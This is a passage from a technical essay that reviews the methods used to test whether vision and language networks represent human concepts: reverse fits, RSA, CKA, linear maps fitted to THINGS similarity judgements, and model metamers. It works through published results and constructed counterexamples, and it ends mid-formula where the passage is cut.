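The results were much less tidy on three older image datasets, whose factors include position, size and colour. The results for DINOv3-B/16 are below.

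| Images | Forward fit, trained | Forward fit, random | Reverse fit, trained | Reverse fit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat white shapes) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes (one object in a room) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D (an object on a robot arm) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Random weights always gave a better reverse fit than trained ones, but never a better forward fit. The reverse fit is probably better because very little changes in these images except the factors. In 3D Shapes, the factors account for 84% of the variance in the raw pixels. A random network whose features stay close to the pixels keeps this high figure, while much of the variance in a trained network's features comes from other things. Measuring each reverse fit as a share of its ceiling puts the trained network ahead on MPI3D, with 53% against 42% for the random one.

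The encoding of the factors can also change whether the trained or the random network leads. On 3D Shapes, the random network led by 0.56 when cyclic factors, such as angles, were encoded as a sine and a cosine, but the trained network led by 0.08 when every factor was a single number. The lead switched in two of the six comparisons between trained and random transformers on these datasets. As with the days of the week, a reverse fit is meaningful only for a particular choice of concepts and of the numbers that encode them.

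### Networks and monkey brains

In neuroscience, researchers had often tested how well a vision network's features predict the activity of neurons, and some networks predicted it well enough to be called "brain-like". *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also tested the reverse. It recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects, and used their activity to predict the units of artificial networks.

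*Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (York University, 2026) reports that monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces, and another 300 showing the objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations. The best networks predicted about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons.

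The asymmetry does not seem to arise just because the experimenters could record only a small sample of neurons, which might predict anything poorly. When Muzellec and Kar compared monkeys with each other, neurons from each monkey predicted the other's about equally well. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they also report that the units neurons predict best are better than the worst-predicted units at predicting which objects people and monkeys confuse or tell apart.

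This version of the test doesn't need a list of concepts, so a low score can't be due to a list that was too short. If a unit can't be predicted from hundreds of neurons that respond to many aspects of an image, it is more likely to reflect something the monkey's visual system does not represent, at least linearly and in that part of the brain.

Discarding information can nevertheless improve a network's reverse fit. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained image networks with an extra penalty that concentrated the features' variance in fewer directions, then compared the networks with recordings from 168 sites in macaque cortex. With the strongest penalty, the reverse fit rose from 12% to 29%.

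Kostousov and colleagues call the loss of forward fit modest, but they also report that the harmonic mean of the two fits rose from about 20% to 31%. Together, these figures imply that the forward fit fell from around half or more to about a third. The networks became easier to predict from the neurons but worse at predicting them, so a higher reverse fit is not necessarily an improvement.

### Is the strong form a reasonable demand?

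Each of these measures tests a different part of the criterion.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Forward fit on new inputs | The weak form, for inputs of the same kind |
| Forward fit in a new style | Whether the same weights satisfy the weak form on a wider range of inputs |
| Reverse fit | The extra requirement of the strong form |
| Spectral concentration | Whether the directions of greatest variance are linear in the concepts |

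Control tasks and random networks test neither form. They help to establish whether a network passed the weak form because of something it learned.

A low reverse fit rules out the strong form for the chosen concepts, but the network may still represent those concepts well. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when concepts are encoded along a curve or in directions with little variance. Rare concepts will often have little variance. Suppose a feature is 1 when something in the picture is on fire and 0 otherwise, and one picture in a thousand contains a fire. The feature's variance is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a similar feature that is on half the time. The fire feature would contribute almost nothing to the reverse fit, however important fires are.

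Kutluozen and colleagues doubt that we should expect general-purpose networks to satisfy the strong form, and they seem to be right. People use these networks to identify birds, read signs and inspect X-rays, and those tasks require far more information than the positions of six figures. Choosing models by their reverse fit would also favor the smallest DINOv3 model over the largest, although the largest locates the figures more accurately.

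It is fairer to expect the strong form to hold for a network with a narrow purpose, like the one in the simulation. It is also fairer to ask for evidence of it from anyone who claims that a network organises its features mainly around certain concepts. An accurate probe can't support that claim. The best result for any trained transformer in these tests was 53% of the ceiling.

For most other purposes, a reverse fit of 1 is the wrong standard. Muzellec and Kar could compare a network's reverse fit with a better one, how well one monkey's neurons predict another's. A list of twelve positions or forty facial attributes provides no such standard, because nobody would expect most of a person's brain activity to represent the items on that list.

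## What does a matching similarity structure show?

Probes and reverse fits both need a list of concept scores, and nobody has a complete list. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not need one. It tests whether the inputs that are close together in a network's features are also the inputs that people find alike. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* for neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brains with computer models but did not know which neuron corresponded to which unit of the model.

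### Two tables of distances

The researcher runs n inputs through the network, records their features, and computes a distance for every pair of inputs. One common choice is the squared distance

d²(i, j) = ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two feature vectors. Another is 1 minus the correlation between the vectors. The researcher then makes a second table for people, using concept scores, similarity judgements or brain recordings. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

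The rows and columns of both tables are the inputs, so the researcher can compare the tables without matching units to neurons or fitting anything. *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) describes a comparison of human brain scans with single-cell recordings from monkeys. The distances between responses to different objects in inferior temporal cortex were correlated across the two species, although nobody could have paired up the neurons.

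Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made it popular for comparing networks. First subtract each feature's average over the inputs, and do the same for each concept score. Let K_ij be the dot product of the features of inputs i and j, and L_ij the dot product of their concept scores. Then

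CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if no feature is correlated with any concept score.

Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA or RSA based on squared distances, but stretching some directions more than others changes both. No invertible linear transform, including an uneven stretch, changes the result of the colour criterion. RSA and CKA therefore test whether the network's distances resemble people's, not whether a matrix can recover the concepts from the features.

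### The stretched square

Suppose four animals each score 0 or 1 for size and 0 or 1 for danger, so that they sit at the corners of a unit square. One of a network's two features is ten times the size score, and the other is the danger score.

| The two animals differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance in concepts | Squared distance in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 2 | 1 | 100 |
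| Danger only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 101 |

Dividing the first feature by ten recovers both concepts exactly, so the network passes the linear test. But the correlation between the two sets of squared distances is only 0.51, and CKA is 0.71.

If we delete the danger feature, the network can no longer pass, because nothing in it distinguishes a dangerous animal from a harmless one of the same size. Yet the correlation falls only to 0.50, and CKA is still 0.71.

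### The deadly mushroom

The opposite failure, where the similarities match but the network lacks a human concept, is more worrying. For example, human scores for an edible mushroom, a deadly mushroom, a harmless snake and a venomous snake might put mushrooms and snakes 10 apart on one axis, and harmless and deadly things 1 apart on another. If a network has a single feature, which is 0 for mushrooms and 10 for snakes, its distances correlate with the human ones at 0.99996. But the feature is the same for both mushrooms, so no probe of any kind could use it to tell the edible one from the deadly one.

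| Network | RSA, ordinary correlation | RSA, rank correlation | CKA | Forward fit for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with size stretched | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1 and 1 |
| Square with danger deleted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 and 0 |
| Mushrooms and snakes with danger deleted | above 0.999 | 0.87 | above 0.999 | 1 and 0 |

Many studies use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. It separates the first two networks well, but it is 0.87 for a network that has both concepts and also for one that has lost the deadly mushroom.

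Even when all concepts have equal weight, CKA can be high for a network that lacks one of many concepts. If people's judgements depend on 20 uncorrelated concepts with equal variance, and a network represents 19 of them perfectly and the last not at all, CKA is √(19/20), or about 0.97.

Supporters of RSA can reply that the table of distances contains much more information than the score. According to *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, the full table captures what information is available to any linear decoder. This is true because the distances determine the features up to a rotation and a shift. In the stretched square, the distance between animals that differ only in danger is 1, and it would be 0 without the danger feature. The researcher loses this information by reducing two tables to one correlation.

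### When equal similarities guarantee a linear map

Gideoni and colleagues prove that if two systems have the same dot products between all pairs of inputs, a linear map takes one set of features to the other. This follows from their theorem about weighted sums that cancel.

Take any weights a_i and add up the first system's feature vectors with those weights. The squared length of the result is

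Σ a_i a_j K_ij

which depends only on the weights and the dot products. The same weighted sum in the second system therefore has the same length. If one is zero, so is the other, and the condition for a linear map holds. The map preserves all distances, so it can only rotate or reflect the points. Equal distances, rather than equal dot products, give the same result with a constant added to the map.

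A CKA of exactly 1 is enough for this guarantee, because it allows only a difference in overall scale, which a linear transform can include. A rank correlation of 1 doesn't provide the guarantee, because it only requires the distances to be in the same order. Suppose three objects have concept scores of 0, 1 and 3, and a network's only feature takes the values 0, 1 and 9. The distances are in the same order, but no linear function converts the scores into the feature values. Even an ordinary correlation of 1 can be insufficient, since it allows a constant to be added to every distance. A score slightly below 1 guarantees nothing about a concept with little variance, as in the mushroom example.

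The theorem doesn't work in reverse. Gideoni and colleagues note that different dot products rule out only maps that preserve distances. Another linear map can still exist, as it does for the stretched square.

This limits what we can conclude from the measurements of photographs and captions. A picture of buses on a British street and a picture of an old building with a spire had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in DINOv3's features, but their captions had a similarity of 0.44 in a text model. The typical gap between image and caption similarities was 3.3 times the gap between two text models, compared with 1.3 times for the gap between two sizes of DINOv3.

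However, the gap between DINOv3 and the image half of CLIP was 10.9 times as large, although both process images. The measure may reflect differences in how high the similarities are overall, which a linear map could remove. The paper's comparison of analogies, described earlier, is better evidence against a linear map.

### CKA as an average over probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, found a direct connection between CKA and linear probes. Give every input a random number and call the list z. Fit one probe to predict z from the network's features and another to predict it from the concept scores. If the fitting procedure penalises only the size of the probe weights, the two lists of predictions are proportional to Kz and Lz. Their average dot product over many random lists is proportional to

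Σ K_ij L_ij

which is the numerator of CKA. So CKA measures how far the two probes' predictions agree, averaged over random targets.

These probes behave like ridge regression with a very large penalty on the weights. They rely on features that vary a lot and make little use of those that would need large weights, which is why the danger feature contributed so little in the stretched square. If the procedure instead penalises the size of the predictions, the same calculation gives a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Invertible linear transforms don't change the CCA score, so the stretched square gets a perfect score.

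The average covers arbitrary targets, most of which are as meaningless as the phone numbers in the earlier example, so a high average is weak evidence of agreement on any one target, such as danger. Harvey and colleagues also show how to calculate agreement for the best and worst targets. Agreement on a particular concept would be more useful than the average for checking whether that concept is missing.

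The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points onto the other as closely as possible. With suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the probes' predictions are close on average. The converse holds only if the difference between the two tables of dot products is concentrated in a few dimensions.

### Should a score ignore every linear transform?

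Kornblith and colleagues chose a similarity measure that can change when features undergo an invertible linear transform. They proved that any score that ignores such transforms gives the same result for every network with at least as many independent features as there are inputs. CCA ignores them, and therefore cannot distinguish a trained network of that width from random numbers.

They also argued that the scale of a direction is meaningful, because networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components and because training depends on scale. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, a common step that shifts and rescales features. This step is an invertible linear transform, but it changes how a network behaves.

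These are good reasons to prefer CKA for comparing networks. In experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA identified corresponding layers in separately trained networks when CCA could not. But these reasons are weaker grounds for giving up the colour criterion. Researchers can avoid the problem of too many features by testing a probe on new inputs. And although a large feature can make danger easier to read, a model can still represent danger when the feature is small.

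CKA scores are too high when there are few inputs. Two sets of 768 independent random features have an expected CKA of about 0.61 with 500 inputs and about 0.94 with 50, even though the sets are unrelated. When there are many more features than inputs, each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others, so all the similarity tables look alike. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this among CKA's known biases. An unbiased version brings the expected score for unrelated features close to zero, so studies that report CKA should say which version they used.

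Using both CKA and RSA is not much of a safeguard, because both depend mainly on the directions with the most variance. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), unbiased CKA and RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain areas, which suggests that the choice between them made little difference there.

Brain data can introduce a further error that similarity judgements don't. Cai, Schuck and colleagues showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* (2019) that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from brain scans creates spurious structure in the similarity table, and they proposed a statistical method to reduce it.

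### The same distances from different units

Two networks can have nearly the same distances and still organise their units differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra training term pushed each unit to specialise in one digit.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Specialised units |
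|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The similarity scores are relative to ordinarily trained networks. RSA and CKA did not detect the change, although the units now responded quite differently.

This is a problem for anyone who uses RSA to argue that two systems work the same way, but not for the linear criterion, which also ignores which units carry a concept. The small difference on blurred digits is more relevant, because it suggests that two networks can match on one set of inputs and differ on another. Bertram and colleagues conclude that their results limit the conclusions that similarity scores can support but do not invalidate the scores.

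Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure matters less for networks that solve hard tasks. They prove that if two such networks have no spare units and are linear transforms of each other at two adjacent layers, their individual units must match at the earlier layer. But if the networks use ReLU units, the most common kind, each pair of matching units can still differ in scale by its own factor. One network's danger unit could be ten times larger than the other's, so the two networks' distances could differ as much as in the stretched square.

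### Training on eight classes

Many comparisons with people use the THINGS odd-one-out judgements. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) examines how detailed a network's training labels need to be.

Researchers took the features of an existing network, such as CLIP, for the ImageNet photographs and found the three directions of greatest variance. They split the photographs at the median of each direction, which produced eight classes. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict these classes, and others with the same design to predict the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. To compare each network with people, they measured the distances between objects in the network's features and in the 66 dimensions fitted to the THINGS judgements, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.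 They chose the best layer using 370 objects and reported the correlation on the other 1,484.

The eight-class network matched people better than the 1,000-class network and every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Its distances were closer to the human ones for 82% of the 1,854 objects. Networks trained on coarse classes with about 10,000 photographs also matched people better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set of roughly a million. Eight classes defined by hand, rather than taken from another network, also produced a better match than the usual 1,000. These classes were based on whether things are natural or artificial, large or small, and indoors or outdoors.

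People's judgements of random triplets depend heavily on broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, which the eight-class network separates clearly. It could therefore score well on RSA while losing finer distinctions, like the network that cannot tell the mushrooms apart. It would be odd to conclude that a network learns more human concepts when it is trained on coarser labels. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising finer categories takes more than this kind of training.

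There is evidence that coarse training does more than discard detail, because keeping only the leading principal components of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the coarse networks' match with brain activity. In ridge regressions from the features to brain responses, coarse networks again did about as well as the 1,000-class network. Fitting the same kind of regression to each of the 66 THINGS dimensions would show whether the eight-class network's large lead on human judgements remains when a linear map is fitted.

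### Concepts in a language model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only on text. For each THINGS object, they showed the model some other definitions with the correct words, then gave it the object's definition and recorded its features as it predicted the word.

They first used RSA to compare the model with itself. The distances the model produced after one example correlated at 0.80 with those it produced after 120, and the correlation reached 0.97 after 24 examples. The model's arrangement of the objects was therefore stable, but this isn't evidence that humans arrange them the same way.

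The comparisons with people gave mixed results. The model's similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. On the THINGS triplets, the odd one out predicted from the model's similarities matched people's choice 52.4% of the time, which is a little over halfway from guessing to the noise ceiling.

The model did better on individual concepts than on odd-one-out choices. Xu and colleagues used its features to predict people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a quality, such as the speed of animals, and the median correlation with the actual ratings was 0.82. We would expect this contrast if the model represents many of the same concepts as people but weights them differently. If so, a fitted linear transform should improve its odd-one-out choices.

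However, some of the shortfall seems to come from missing information. The model made the most errors when people's choices depended on colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues fitted a linear regression from its features to the human THINGS dimensions, the largest gaps were in the dimensions for colour, followed by texture and shape. The regression is more useful than the overall similarity score because it shows which concepts the features fail to predict.

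### Matching concepts one by one

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of CKA and CCA, which measure how similar two networks are without identifying what they share. Its alternative uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's features as a long list of components, most of them zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to a recognisable concept.

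Two networks can agree in two ways. In translation, the components found in one network can reconstruct the other network's features. In concept consistency, the same components are active in both networks for the same input. In one set of experiments, training for one kind of agreement did not reliably produce the other. A good map between two sets of features therefore does not by itself show that the components match one to one.

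They also tested whether people could see the matches. Participants looked at the images that most strongly activated a component in one network, then chose which of two other sets of images came from the corresponding component in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for components with good alignment scores as for components from networks trained without alignment, and 1.5 times as high as for components that scored badly despite alignment training. If people were right half the time without alignment, they would be right about 73% of the time for the well-aligned components and 65% for the badly aligned ones.

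The study supports using the alignment score to measure whether two networks have components that look alike to people. It is much weaker evidence that the components are human concepts, because people can match two sets of pictures by a shared texture or background that they would not use to classify the objects.

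## What does a linear map fitted to human judgements show?

A network can score poorly on RSA just because it gives the right concepts the wrong scales, and linear probes need concept scores. Researchers can avoid both problems by fitting a matrix that transforms the features so that the network's similarities predict people's judgements. Camera makers similarly fit a 3 by 3 matrix to correct a camera's colours, but they have target X, Y and Z values. Researchers have only people's choices to fit, and their matrix may have a million entries instead of nine.

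### How the fit works

Let x_i be the network's features for image i, and let W be a square matrix. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their transformed features:

s_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j)

These similarities go into the same softmax rule as SPoSE's, which gives the probability that a person picks each image as the odd one out. A computer then adjusts W to minimise

−(average log-probability of the choices people made) + λR(W)

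where R(W) is a penalty and λ is its strength. The simplest penalty is the sum of the squared entries of W. If λ is very large, this penalty pushes every similarity to zero, and the model gives each answer a probability of one third. A common alternative is

R(W) = min over γ of ‖W − γI‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This measures how far W is from merely multiplying all the features by the same number γ, so a very large λ brings back the network's original similarities.

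In the earlier example of the stretched square, a matrix can undo the stretch in one network but cannot restore the danger feature missing from the other. The fit therefore distinguishes the two networks, even though their RSA and CKA scores were almost the same.

A perfect fit would also establish the weak form. Gideoni and colleagues proved that equal dot products guarantee a linear map from the transformed features to the human concept scores. The fitted transform is itself linear, so the two combine into one linear map from the model's original features to those scores. Real fits are approximate, so they can miss concepts that rarely affect a choice.

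As with probes, researchers have to test W on images they didn't use to fit it, because new triplets of the same images would be too easy a test.

### Which networks agree with people?

*Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2016) describes an early version of the method. Features from a network trained to classify objects explained much of the variation in people's similarity judgements of animal photographs, but missed some of the main distinctions people made. Peterson and colleagues therefore adapted the features to fit the judgements.

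*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a large collection of networks on 1.46 million THINGS judgements, with and without a fitted matrix. Without one, the correlation between a network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs and its agreement with people was only 0.10. The number of parameters made no difference. Networks with different designs but the same training objective agreed with people about equally often. Agreement varied a good deal among ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives, and it also depended on the training data.

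Fitting a matrix improved agreement substantially. The best networks, most of them trained on captioned images, all reached between 60% and 61.5%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more data alone would close the gap to VICE, which reaches 64%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the networks because they had to predict judgements about new images, while VICE can only handle images from its training data.

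Without refitting, the matrices also brought the networks closer to people's judgements in two other studies, in which participants arranged photographs on a screen by similarity. This is good evidence that the fit captures more than the peculiarities of one task.

The same paper tested the weak form more directly by using ridge regression to predict 45 VICE dimensions from the features. For most networks, the regression explained over 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to people's choices, but less in the minor ones. The dimensions for food and animals were easy to recover, while those for sports equipment and royal objects were harder.

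### The gLocal transform

A matrix fitted only to these judgements can damage the features for other purposes. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) compared the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in a CLIP model's features before and after applying a matrix fitted with the simple penalty. Only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. With a penalty on the matrix's distance from a scaled identity matrix instead, 73.7% did.

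Their gLocal ("global-local") transform adds another term to the fit. For each photograph, this term converts the original similarities to all the other photographs into probabilities, highest for the closest photographs, and penalises changes to these probabilities under W. This raised the share to 76.3%. The table gives other results for a CLIP model.

| | Original features | Simple penalty | gLocal |
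|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy after five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The two fitted matrices predict people's choices equally well, but one makes new categories much harder to learn and the other makes them slightly easier. The judgements evidently leave much of the matrix undetermined. Random triplets rarely test the difference between two kinds of mushroom, so preserving it does little to improve the fit, and the simple penalty shrinks directions that don't help. If W is invertible, a probe could still recover those distinctions, but it would need more than five examples.

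The gLocal transform did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect those networks lack some concepts people use, in which case rearranging their features would not be enough.

### AligNet

A network that lacks a concept needs different features, just as MacAdam's film needed different sensitivities rather than a better correction afterwards. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a fitted matrix to retrain whole networks. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that they did not simply train on the THINGS judgements because the dataset has too few images, so large networks quickly overfit to them and forget much of what they could do before.

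The method, called AligNet, has three steps:

1. Fit a matrix and a constant to SigLIP, a network trained on images and text. This raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The targets were probabilities estimated by VICE rather than single choices, so the fitted model, called the teacher, also learned how uncertain people are.
2. Use the teacher to judge ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Each triplet has two photographs from one cluster of similar images and one from another.
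3. Train other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the retrained networks, the team collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. On triplets from three broadly different categories, retraining raised the networks' agreement with people from 36–57% to 66–69%. A typical participant matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the retrained networks predicted the majority answer better. Retraining also improved results in 32 of 40 tests where the networks had to learn categories from one example each.

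These practical gains are substantial, but they were measured in the retrained networks, so they don't show whether the originals met the linear criterion. The retrained networks also learned from the teacher's answers rather than directly from people's. If SigLIP's features lack a distinction that people make, the networks cannot learn it from those answers.

### Testing the test

Researchers often treat the network with the best fit as the best model of human vision. Avitan and Golan checked whether this works when the right answer is known. For each of twenty vision models, they fitted a matrix to 4.5 million THINGS judgements, using the scaled-identity penalty. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models on images not used in fitting.

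| Model | Trained on | No matrix | One weight per feature | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Images and captions | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | Labelled images | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR-L | Unlabelled images | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Labelled images | 40.9% | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Labelled images | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
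| Average of all twenty | | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.5% |

The full matrix improves every model and narrows the gap between the best and worst of the twenty from 17 percentage points to 9. SimCLR-L rises from 17th place to fifth.

The researchers then replaced people with the fitted models. Each simulation had four steps:

1. Choose one fitted model as the source of the data.
2. Generate its answers to new random triplets. Before applying the softmax, divide the similarities by a number T, chosen so that the answers are as variable as people's. For similarities of 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the likeliest answer from 67% to 51%.
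3. Fit all twenty models to these answers from scratch, including the source, which has to learn its matrix again.
4. Check which model best predicts the answers for new images.

If the usual method is sound, the source should rank first. Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations at each of 18 sample sizes and measured how often the source ranked first, which they call model recovery accuracy.

| Simulated judgements used for fitting | Source came first |
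|---|---|
| Thousands | Less than 20% of the time |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

Picking a model at random would be right 5% of the time, so the fits carry information about the source. But even 100,000 judgements, a large experiment by most standards, would usually point to the wrong model.

Adding ten more models lowered recovery to about 70% with 4.2 million judgements. Even the broad type of model was hard to identify. The selected model had the same kind of training objective as the source 73.7% of the time, where there were three kinds of objective. It had the same kind of architecture 70.3% of the time, where there were two kinds and guessing would be right about half the time.

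Recovery counts only first place, so a narrow loss counts the same as a large one. But researchers who name a winner from a table of accuracies also rely on first place.

### Why the wrong model wins

Models with more features have larger matrices, which might let them fit anything. To rule this out, Avitan and Golan reduced every model to its 500 leading principal components, which made all the matrices the same size, but recovery did not improve.

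The errors were also systematic. CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first on data that other models had generated, while four of the twenty models ranked, on average, worse than second on their own data. CLIP ResNet-50 also has the highest accuracy on the real judgements, but its small lead over ViT-L/16 there could easily come from the same bias.

A regression on the differences in accuracy between the source and its rivals pointed to two likely causes. One is how far the fitted matrix shifts a model's geometry, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the model's tables of squared distances before and after the fit. Models with large shifts were harder to identify as the source and easier to beat as rivals. The shift was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which was often less accurate than a rival on its own data.

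Every source had already been fitted to people, so all the simulated answers resembled human ones. This plausibly explains the result, because a model whose original features are close to the human arrangement needs only a small correction to predict such answers. A source that started far away has to relearn a large correction from noisy answers, while the penalty pulls it back towards its original features.

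The other likely cause is the effective dimensionality of the source after fitting, which is

(Σ v_k)² / Σ v_k²

where v_k is the variance of the k-th principal component. Four components with equal variances give 4, while variances of 50, 30, 10 and 10 give about 2.8. Sources with a higher effective dimensionality were harder to identify, perhaps because there is more to estimate when the variance is spread over many directions. The evidence for this is weaker. When the researchers used another measure of dimensionality, its effect was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of the shift remained. Both results rest on only twenty models.

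### Accuracy against identifiability

One remedy is to use a less flexible map, such as one weight per feature, or no map at all. In the simulations, this made the source easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. Anyone choosing a method by accuracy alone would pick the full matrix, which is the worst of these options for telling models apart. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that, for models of the brain, maps with many free parameters can reveal real similarities between two systems but also hide important differences.

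Some of that flexibility may be unnecessary. For 16 of the 20 models, a matrix with only 30 outputs predicted the THINGS judgements slightly better than the full matrix.

A good fit after a free linear map therefore supports the weak form, at least for the concepts that affect people's choices on such triplets. It does not show which model is more human-like. To some extent, the criterion should behave this way. Two cameras with different sensors can both meet the Luther condition, and no test of their corrected colours will tell them apart. Likewise, if the features of two networks are invertible linear transforms of each other, the best possible fit to people is the same for both, however many judgements we collect. But the difference between the networks matters to a scientist who wants to know how human vision works, even though a photographer can ignore the difference between the cameras.

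The simulations are also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates, whereas in a real experiment the source is a person and none of the candidates is. But the exact percentages depend on the twenty models and on using random triplets, so we can't infer from them how often published comparisons are wrong.

### The case for flexible maps

People differ, so it would be unreasonable to require a network to match a person without any adjustment. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, adjusted a general model of image similarity to each of eight people, who had all arranged the same 100 photographs. They gave each of the model's 1,792 features its own weight for each person and penalised weights far from 1. They used the adjusted models to retrain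 networks that predict each person's brain activity. These networks reflected which participants had judged the photographs in similar ways, while networks retrained on the general model did not.

This supports a fairly modest form of flexibility, with one weight per feature for each person. That requires 1,792 numbers per person, compared with 3.2 million for a full matrix. This approach also agrees with Higashi's finding that different weights on shared axes were generally enough to explain disagreements about faces.

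Even one person's judgements change with context, which no single matrix can capture. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Under a fixed map, the dog is the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. With a photograph of a deer as context, people pick the canoe. The paper's method uses the context image to determine a second matrix, which changes how much each direction in the features counts. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a fixed map, and it helped AligNet models too.

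Such changes are compatible with the weak form, since people may use the same concepts in every context but weight them differently. But the extra flexibility probably makes models even harder to tell apart. Born and colleagues note that quite different base models performed about equally well once they combined AligNet training with context.

That wouldn't matter for many practical purposes. Someone who wants to predict which photographs a customer will find similar, or to learn a new category from a few examples, can use whichever map works best.

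### Possible remedies

Avitan and Golan suggest that researchers who need to identify the better model change the metrics, the models or the stimuli. They also recommend running simulations like theirs to check whether a planned experiment could identify the right model.

A better metric might allow only the kinds of adjustment needed to turn one person's judgements into another's. If people differ mainly in how they weight shared axes, a network whose features need a full matrix to match human judgements is less like a person than one whose features need only new weights. This seems the most principled way to limit the map, but few experiments collect enough judgements from each person to do it.

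Models can also be changed through training so that human-like similarities emerge with little or no fitting afterwards. AligNet produces such similarities by training on a stand-in for human judgements, so its agreement with people is weak evidence that the original training produces human-like vision. The retrained networks also become more similar to one another, which is useful for making them all match people but doesn't help us find out which one matched people before retraining.

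Changing the stimuli may be the most promising option, because most random triplets are easy or uninformative. Suppose two models predict people's choices equally well on random triplets, but only one has a feature for danger. Two deadly mushrooms and an edible one could distinguish the models if people who recognize the species choose the edible mushroom as the odd one out. Random sampling would almost never produce such a triplet, so researchers can instead search for triplets on which the fitted models disagree and ask people to judge those.

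## Do the model and the person confuse the same inputs?

In his proof, Horn starts with two lights that give a camera the same readings and asks whether they look alike to a person. Researchers can test a network the same way by finding two inputs with the same features and showing both to people. If people put them in different categories, no function of the features, linear or otherwise, can give the human answer for both.

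### Making a model metamer

A model metamer is an input that gives a network the same features at a chosen layer as a reference input, such as a photograph of a dog, even though it may look nothing like the reference. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and changed the pixels a little at a time to reduce the mismatch

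‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

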